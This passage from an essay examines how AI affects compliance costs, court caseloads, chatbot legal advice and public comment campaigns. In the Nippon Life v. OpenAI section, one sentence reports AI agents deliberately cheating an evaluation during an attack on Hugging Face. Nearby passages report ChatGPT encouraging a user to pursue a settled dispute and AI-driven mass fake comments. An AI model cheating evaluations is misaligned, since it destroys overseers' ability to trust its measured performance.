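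Trebbi and colleagues count only a firm's own employees, while in the other study the gap between small and large banks is widest for outside consultants. Trebbi and colleagues justify leaving out outside advisers by citing industry surveys in which advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but those are industry-wide averages. A firm of 12 that pays an accountant to handle its filings would appear in their data to have almost no compliance costs. The burden on the smallest firms is therefore probably heavier than the curve suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

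### Compliance software before language models

Technology has not always made compliance cheaper for small firms. *RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, studied a 2014 American rule that required brokers who hold customers' assets to prove that they had proper internal controls. Many had to replace old record systems. Compared with brokers the rule did not cover, the covered brokers' IT budgets grew by 24% and their profits fell by 14%. According to McCombs School of Business' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, smaller firms' budgets rose by 30% and their profits fell by 24%.

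The new systems also helped firms supervise their staff, and the chance of a customer complaint or misconduct case fell by four percentage points. For the smallest brokers, though, the avoided damages were less than a tenth of the extra IT spending. Takeovers increased and the market became more concentrated.

Those brokers had to buy and install large systems, whereas a firm can rent a language model by the month. *RegGuard* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about drug regulation and costs about $180 to $200 a month to run, not counting the cost of building it. The paper argues that the assistant pays for itself if a team saves 20 to 40 hours a month, but doesn't measure whether any team does.

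The tools may not need the most expensive models. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025), small specialised models were 38% more accurate on legal and regulatory work than the best general model, at an eightieth of the cost. The 38% is relative, so if the general model got 60% of items right, the specialised ones would get about 83%.

### Savings and errors with current tools

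The best measurement of savings comes from one financial institution. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *ComplianceNLP*, built a system that reads new financial rules, extracts their requirements and checks whether the firm's internal policies cover them. The system ran alongside the existing process for four months and handled 9,847 regulatory updates. Analysts became 3.1 times as efficient, so 100 hours of work would take about 32. That is close to the 80% cut in the example above, but it applies to only one part of compliance. One of the researchers works for an AI company.

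In the four-month run, the system caught an estimated 96% of the problems it was looking for, and about 91% of its alerts were correct. In a separate test on 150 documents, it missed about two obligations per 100 pages. A more sensitive setting cut missed obligations to 0.7 per document but raised false alerts from 1.3 to 3.7 a day, which Guo and colleagues report that analysts found acceptable. A bank's analysts can deal with a false alert or notice a missing obligation, but the owner of a small firm may have nobody to ask.

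Firms have adopted AI widely but mostly not deeply. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) of 411 American investment advisers found that 80% had formally adopted AI tools, but only 37% had policies for testing what the tools produce. Compliance budgets and staffing were about the same as in 2025, so any savings had not yet reduced spending. This may be partly because AI also creates compliance work, since 72% of the firms had increased their testing of how they use it.

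The compliance company ACA Group surveyed 201 American investment managers and found that the average firm used AI in fewer than two of 20 compliance and operations tasks, and that 36% used it in none (A-Team Insight, *Buy-Side AI Adoption Moves Into the Execution Phase*). CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) found that about 53% of community banks were piloting AI or using it in limited ways.

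No study seems to have tested whether AI saves small firms proportionally more than large ones, but figures on who uses AI suggest that it may not. A post on Futurium, a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, reports that 55% of large firms in the EU used AI for any purpose in 2025, compared with 30.4% of medium-sized firms and 17% of small ones. If the same shares used it for the $100,000 duty and saved 80%, the average cost per worker would fall from $10,000 to $8,640 in firms with 10 workers and from $100 to $56 in firms with 1,000. Small firms would save more dollars per worker but a smaller percentage of their costs.

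Small firms' compliance costs also depend on what outside advisers charge. In 2025, community banks attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs and just over a quarter of their consulting costs to compliance (CSBS 2025). If an accountant uses AI but charges the same fee, the bank saves nothing.

### Avoiding a rule, or benefiting from it

A large firm can sometimes avoid a rule by moving the activity to another state or country. If a rule costs 1% of revenue and moving costs $500,000, a firm with $100 million in revenue saves $1 million a year by moving and recovers the cost in six months. A firm with $2 million in revenue saves $20,000 a year and needs 25 years. AI can compare the rules of 50 states for either firm for little money, but only the large firm can afford to move.

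A large firm also gains more from testing many contracts or corporate structures against a rule's wording, as multinationals have long done with tax. A change that saves 0.1% of costs is worth $1 million to a firm with costs of $1 billion and $2,000 to a firm with costs of $2 million. But Trebbi and colleagues found that firms operating in several states spend a larger share of their wage bill on compliance than single-state firms of the same size.

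Small firms can avoid some rules by letting a larger firm do the regulated part of the work. Only about 5% of American brokers hold customers' assets. The others pass the assets to one that does, so they avoid the stricter rules but have to share their fees. Cheaper compliance could let more of them hold the assets themselves and keep the whole fee.

Large firms may also benefit from complicated rules, because they keep rivals out. If a rule costs every seller $1 million, an established company with a million customers pays $1 per customer and a newcomer with 10,000 customers pays $100. If AI cuts the cost by 80%, these figures fall to 20 cents and $20, so the rule protects the established company much less. The company then has more reason to favour requirements that AI can't meet, such as large capital reserves or physical inspections.

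Some evidence suggests that regulation favours large firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most average effects were modest. Technology firms' profits fell 2.1%, and the overall cost of production rose by 0.1 to 0.6%. But the costs fell on small firms, and large firms benefited from the resulting market concentration. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store.

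*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that a 10% increase in an industry's restrictions is associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no similar change in the number of large ones. It measures regulation with RegData, a database that counts restrictive words in federal rules. Trebbi and colleagues point out that this count can rise when the government deregulates, as it did after a 2005 law exempted oil and gas producers from some environmental rules.

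None of this shows that large firms wanted the rules in order to keep rivals out. Trebbi and colleagues mention the possibility but don't test it, and a rule can help large firms even if no one planned that.

### Whether cheap compliance leads to longer rules

If AI cut the cost of complying with each page of rules by 80% and legislators responded by writing five times as many pages, the duty would cost $100,000 again and the gap would return to $9,900 per employee. No study seems to have measured whether this happens. The nearest evidence is that American firms' spending on compliance rose from 1.49% to 1.59% of wages between 2002 and 2014, while computing got much cheaper. New rules on banks, hospitals and drug makers are a more likely cause of that rise than cheaper computers.

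Longer rules would also be harder for AI to handle if they contained more cross-references. Guo and colleagues found that the source text supported their system's output 97.1% of the time when a provision had no cross-references, but only 84.6% of the time when it had three or more.

O'Keefe and Frazier worry that legislators might impose costly rules too early, expecting AI to make compliance cheap later. They propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a bill on AI models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. It would apply only after an official had found software that could tell whether a model was covered, with error rates of at most 1% and at a price of at most $10,000 per model. This would limit the cost for every firm, whereas an exemption helps only the firms below its threshold.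 But they concede that the cost savings would be hard to measure and that the law could take effect too late to prevent the harm.

### Small firms

A ten-person firm handles payroll taxes regularly but has no experience with a new privacy law. AI should help it most with unfamiliar rules, because it already knows how to do the routine work. Some of this help won't reduce its spending. Negi et al. (2026) write in *ReCon* that smaller organisations often skip compliance checks because they lack experienced staff. If a chatbot tells the owner about a rule the firm had ignored, and the firm starts complying, its costs rise slightly from zero and its risk of a fine falls. The firm may well be better off, but a study of compliance spending would record a heavier burden.

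Firms with a few hundred employees may have the most to gain from AI assistance as a share of their costs. They have outgrown many exemptions but don't yet have enough work for many specialists, so software that does a specialist's work would be worth more to them than to a firm that already has a compliance department. Such software could also make it less costly for a small firm to grow past the size at which a rule starts to apply.

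Cheaper compliance also weakens the case for exempting small firms. Suppose a firm of ten is exempt from the $100,000-a-year duty, and legislators end the exemption because AI has cut the cost to $20,000. The firm goes from paying nothing to paying $2,000 per employee, while a competitor just above the old threshold saves $80,000 a year.

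## How courts, legislatures and lobbies are changing the rules

Courts may tighten their procedures once AI makes claims easy to file, just as legislators may end an exemption once AI makes a duty easy to meet. A chatbot can draft a complaint in minutes, but a judge still has to read it. Suppose a court handles 1,000 cases a year and spends two hours on each. If AI brings in 20% more cases and every case takes 40% longer, the court needs 3,360 hours instead of 2,000. With the same number of judges, people wait longer or get less attention.

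Arbel cites evidence that judges give each case less attention when caseloads rise. When appeals against government agencies surged, American appeals courts examined ordinary civil appeals less closely. Another study found that judges whose caseloads fell put more work into each case. Less scrutiny on appeal helps whoever won in the lower court.

### Arbel's legal thermostats

Arbel also expects that when there are more cases than judges can handle, judges and legislators will make claims harder to bring or win until caseloads fall. He calls the rules they can adjust in this way "legal thermostats". These rules usually have other purposes too, so it is hard to tell how much any one change is due to concern about caseloads.

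One of Arbel's examples is the standard for complaints in American federal courts. Judges used to dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts could support it. In 2007 and 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must make the claim plausible, largely because it worried about the cost of discovery. According to research he cites, the change had little effect except on plaintiffs without lawyers, who now face more dismissals.

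Another way to limit lawsuits is to require people to take their complaints elsewhere first. After lawsuits by prisoners rose sharply in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to finish the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. Workers who allege discrimination must first go to a federal agency, and one study found that only 16% of their claims later reached a federal court. Arbel puts the share at 3.6% of unresolved claims, but his figures give 3.6% of all claims and about 4.9% of unresolved ones. Some of the claims that never reached court were weak, so these percentages don't show how many good claims the extra step keeps out.

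Courts can also change what a person has to prove. In 2013, the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to win claims that an employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. Workers must now show that the employer would not have acted without the retaliatory motive, not just that it was one of the employer's motives. The Court mentioned frivolous claims as one reason. A chatbot can help someone write a plausible complaint, but it can't supply evidence of what an employer would otherwise have done.

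AI makes it harder to control the number of filings by adjusting paperwork requirements. Suppose an acceptable complaint takes $1,000 worth of effort. Someone with a strong claim worth $6,000 files, and someone with a weak claim worth $600 doesn't. If AI cuts the effort to $100, both file. To deter the weak claimant again, the court would have to require more than six times as much work. That would cost a person without AI over $6,000, so the strong claimant would also give up if she didn't use AI.

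Arbel fears that people who can finally afford to go to court will find their rights have shrunk. He says readers should reject his central claim if AI has had no meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years. Federal filings have already risen, but his prediction about shrinking rights is harder to test, because judges rarely say they narrowed a right to save time.

### Who bears each measure

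The same measure can affect a one-shotter and a repeat player very differently.

| Measure | Effect on a one-shotter | Effect on a repeat player |
|---|---|---|
| Higher filing fees | Small claims may stop being worth bringing, unless the court waives the fee | Mass filers may drop their smallest claims |
| More demanding complaints | She may need facts that only her opponent has | It can reuse a complaint that has already worked |
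| Early proof of injury and its cause, which some courts require in mass pollution cases | She must pay for expert evidence before she knows whether the case will continue | As the defendant, it can get weak claims dismissed sooner |
| Complaining to the institution first | She has another deadline to miss | It learns about strong claims early and can settle them |
| Page limits | She must work out which points matter | Its lawyers do this routinely |
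| A duty to check citations | She can check that a case exists, but may not understand it | Its lawyers have databases and training |

AI helps one-shotters with most of these hurdles. It can shorten a document, remind someone of a deadline or fill in an agency's form. It helps least with expert evidence and with facts the opponent keeps to itself.

Higher filing fees with generous waivers could reduce mass lawsuits while protecting the poorest claimants, although people just above the limit for a waiver would still suffer. Arbel calls filing fees crude and regressive because they deter people who can't pay as well as people with bad claims. But a company that sues over thousands of small debts pays the fee every time and can't get a waiver. In the earlier example, suing over a $600 debt earned the company $60 on average. An extra $100 fee would turn that into a $40 loss. If debtors who lost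 had to repay the fee, the company would recover $35 of it on average and lose $5.

### What courts have done about AI filings

Most of the new court rules are about accuracy. The Federal Court of Canada requires people to declare AI-generated text in the documents they file. British Columbia's appeal court instead makes everyone responsible for the accuracy of what they file, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026) tells both lawyers and litigants to review AI-assisted material carefully. Declarations will become less useful as AI spreads, because a judge who sees one on nearly every document will still have to check all the documents.

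The consequences of breaking these rules vary. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, forbids invented cases and fabricated evidence. Sookman (2026) lists decisions in which Canadian courts and tribunals ignored arguments that relied on invented cases, which is fairly mild because the person's other arguments still count. A Nova Scotia court was harsher in August 2026, when it threw out a self-represented man's appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings (Mach 2026, *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*). Lawyers have been penalised too. Mondaq describes a 2025 case in which a Canadian court awarded special costs after a lawyer cited non-existent cases and was not open about using AI.

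Accuracy rules don't reduce how much judges have to read. Canadian judges say that filings by self-represented people have become cleaner but longer, and need more checking (Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*). In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant submissions, and won't always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Her ruling doesn't identify any specific AI error. She suspected AI because filings had become longer, more confused and more aggressive (Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). A Vancouver lawyer told Mach that the province already had too few judges, so AI may be only one cause of the delays.

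A shorter explanation of a ruling saves a judge time but does more harm to people who rarely go to court than to frequent litigants. A company's lawyers usually know why an argument failed, but someone without a lawyer may be able to ask only the chatbot that suggested it, which may then suggest another bad argument.

American courts can also require persistent litigants to get permission before they file anything else. Such an order restricts only one person, so it is a much narrower remedy than a higher fee. Fines don't always stop these litigants. The man who had to pay over $66,000 after repeatedly filing invented citations has appealed with a 456-page brief, according to Strom. The award covered less than a third of the more than $210,000 his opponents said he had cost them. A lawyer who defends employers told Strom that cases against self-represented people cost about 10% to 15% more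 than usual.

Repeat players also file defective papers, but they don't seem to face similar orders. In Connecticut, debt buyers usually won even when their papers were incomplete. Unlike a 400-page brief, which a judge notices at once, a missing page in a routine debt file goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

Public authorities have misused AI in court too. In September 2026, the English Court of Appeal criticised a police officer who had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a crime victim's personal statement. The officer had uploaded the victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" version, to get the highest sentence (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). The offender raised the use of AI when he sought to appeal his sentence. Many defendants could not tell if a statement against them had been written this way.

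### Judges who use AI

Arbel thinks courts should respond mainly by using AI themselves, to manage cases and to help judges with their work, so that they can handle more claims without narrowing people's rights. Adoption has been uneven. A law professor quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) says over 60% of American federal judges have used AI in their work at least once, though that includes judges who tried it once and stopped. Only about 15 of the 135 judges surveyed in San Diego responded, and several of them had given up on AI after the tools produced inaccurate information.

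Judges make the same mistakes as lawyers. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. Courts have responded mostly with guidelines. Salyzyn (2026) reports in *Summarize This?* that the Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines on AI in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts published their own.

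Two uses of AI could help ordinary people directly. The review tool being tested in Los Angeles can check a company's papers even when the person it sued never responds. Florida has a multilingual chatbot that guides people without lawyers through court filings, so they are less likely to submit something the court will reject.

AI that summarises filings for judges could favour repeat players, because a company with 10,000 cases could learn which wording produces a favourable summary, while a tenant has only one attempt. There seems to be no evidence yet that any company has done this. A court could make it harder by changing its software or having staff read a random sample of the original documents.

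### Who may give legal advice

American states ban practising law without a licence, which usually includes giving legal advice and drafting legal documents for others as well as speaking for them in court. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who gave them the help a chatbot can now give would be breaking the law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

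In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and described the licensing law as protection against "pretenders". Lawyers later came to see companies that did legal work as competition, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. A ban on legal advice from chatbots could likewise protect clients, lawyers' incomes or both.

The original version of New York Senate Bill S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give, and would have let people sue over violations, according to the law firm Dechert. The bill covered companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not developers that only license the technology to them, according to Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*.

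The bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), defended it as consumer protection in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*. A person who pretends to be a doctor and gives harmful advice faces criminal liability, and she wants the same standard for chatbots. Critics answered that the bill went far beyond impersonation. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and professional advice begins. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill, but its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) warned that the bill's breadth could discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee proposed starting with the professions where bad advice most directly threatens people's health, safety or constitutional rights.

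New York senators narrowed bill S07263 in May 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a company would break the law only if it knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not excuse the company, but it would not be liable if a user had deliberately got around its safeguards. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. In June, the bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

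The amendment matters to a tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord can still evict her after accepting part of the rent. Under the first version, the chatbot company's safest course would have been to refuse to answer. The amended version would let the chatbot answer as long as it didn't pose as a lawyer, but it would give her no right to sue if the answer were wrong and she lost her home.

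### An insurer's case against OpenAI

Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI could resolve some of the same questions without a new law. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. According to the insurer, she then gave ChatGPT the correspondence and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings.

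In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to ban OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, which it describes broadly as including legal research, analysis, advice and drafting.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice. It also argues that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intention that the first two claims require. Nippon Life answers that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It has also cited OpenAI's description of its agents taking deliberate steps to cheat an evaluation in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

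Kalish thinks OpenAI's two claims conflict. They are easier to reconcile than that suggests, since a book of legal forms is useful and intends nothing. It is harder to say whether a chatbot that responds to one person's dispute, and encourages her to continue it, is still like a book. The court had not decided the case by early October 2026. Kalish also points out that Nippon Life relies on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law on corporations, which seems to fit OpenAI better.

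If the insurer's account is right, Dela Torre lost her lawyers and spent months on a dispute she had already settled, and the consumer-protection case is at its strongest. But the insurer, rather than Dela Torre, is suing, and the ban it wants would affect everyone in Illinois who uses ChatGPT for a legal problem. In Galanter's terms, this looks like playing for rules, although $300,000 is also a real loss. The insurer argues that someone with no legal experience and injured hands could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. The tool would give the same help to someone with the same injury and a good claim, which is a reason to allow it.

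Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a question of product liability and argues that people turn to chatbots because the legal system fails them. Under this approach, a court could ask whether OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to respond more carefully when a user mentions a signed settlement. Such a design would protect people like Dela Torre without taking legal help away from everyone else.

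### Experiments with help from non-lawyers

Some states have relaxed their rules on who may give legal help and who may own a law firm. Since 2020, Utah has let approved companies offer legal services in new ways, including through non-lawyers and software, while officials monitor complaints. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and it licenses trained non-lawyers to represent people in some smaller matters.

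Supporters say that these services reach people who would otherwise get no help, and that a licensing system can exclude incompetent providers. Opponents worry that unqualified helpers will lose cases that a lawyer would have won, and that outside owners will put profit first. The reforms also benefit large businesses. In 2025, Arizona approved a law firm owned by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, which mostly serves large companies.

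In New York, the non-profit Upsolve wants to train volunteers to help people answer debt suits with a form that consists mostly of tick boxes. A federal judge allowed this in 2022, but an appeals court set the order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a different legal test. The state argues that its licensing law protects people from bad advice, but most of these people will otherwise lose by default, so it makes sense to compare a trained volunteer with no help.

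### Rules for insurers and debt collectors

Some new laws limit how institutions use AI. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. An insurer may use AI to help, but the software can't issue the denial. Texas and Arizona have passed similar laws.

These laws are hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether a doctor signed a denial, but finding out whether the doctor read the file takes more work. Requiring a signature would not prevent the kind of bulk denials alleged in the lawsuits against Cigna. There seems to be no public count of violations or fines under the new laws. A regulator could check how long reviewers spend on each case and compare their decisions with the software's recommendations. Reviewers who follow the software 99.9% of the time probably add little.

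State insurance laws also generally don't apply when a private employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, and most workers with employer insurance are in such plans. These workers depend on federal law, so a state rule requiring human review may not protect them.

Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that require companies to provide more proof when they sue over a debt. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that companies must document that they are suing the right person for the right amount, for example with a recent statement, the original contract or a record of each sale of the debt. Courts must then check the documents. But research in California, Connecticut and Minnesota, which have similar requirements, suggests that courts may not check thoroughly and may be granting judgments in meritless cases.

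Rules that work automatically protect people even if they have no chatbot or lawyer and don't know the rule exists. Virginia became the 14th state to protect $1,000 in a debtor's bank account without requiring the debtor to go to court. If a company wins a $600 judgment against someone with $900 in the bank, it can't take any of that money. The person still owes the debt, but a company that expects to collect less has another reason not to sue over small sums.

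### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies usually ask the public to comment before they adopt a rule. Both powerful and ordinary actors could flood them with comments without a language model. In 2017, the federal communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, while a 19-year-old student had used simple software to send 7.7 million against it.

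Mass comments may have affected an air-quality rule. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regulator for much of the Los Angeles region, voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. It isn't clear how much of the text AI wrote. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency.

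Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, but who paid for it does not seem to be public. Business groups and some cities also opposed the rules, so the comments may not have decided the vote. Three denials in a small sample also can't show how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, partly because people who had sent nothing may have been more likely to reply.

Software can group identical letters, so 20,000 copies of one letter take little longer to read than a single copy. But if AI words each letter differently, reading all 20,000 at two minutes each takes about 670 hours. Agencies can still group letters by argument, with or without AI. They can also ask senders to confirm their identity by email, which would stop some false signatures but also exclude some real people who never click the link.

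Federal agencies are supposed to respond to significant arguments, so 20,000 letters making the same argument should have no more weight than a single letter. Local boards with elected members are easier to influence with mass letters, because the members care how many voters are angry.

Citizens' groups can rent similar software or use an ordinary chatbot, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do so as much as companies. A small group may gain more from using AI to read a 300-page proposal and find a mistake that the agency has to address. This takes only one good comment, and the group doesn't have to hide who wrote it. If agencies respond to the flood of written comments by paying less attention to them, meetings with officials will matter more, and few residents' groups can afford to send someone to them regularly.
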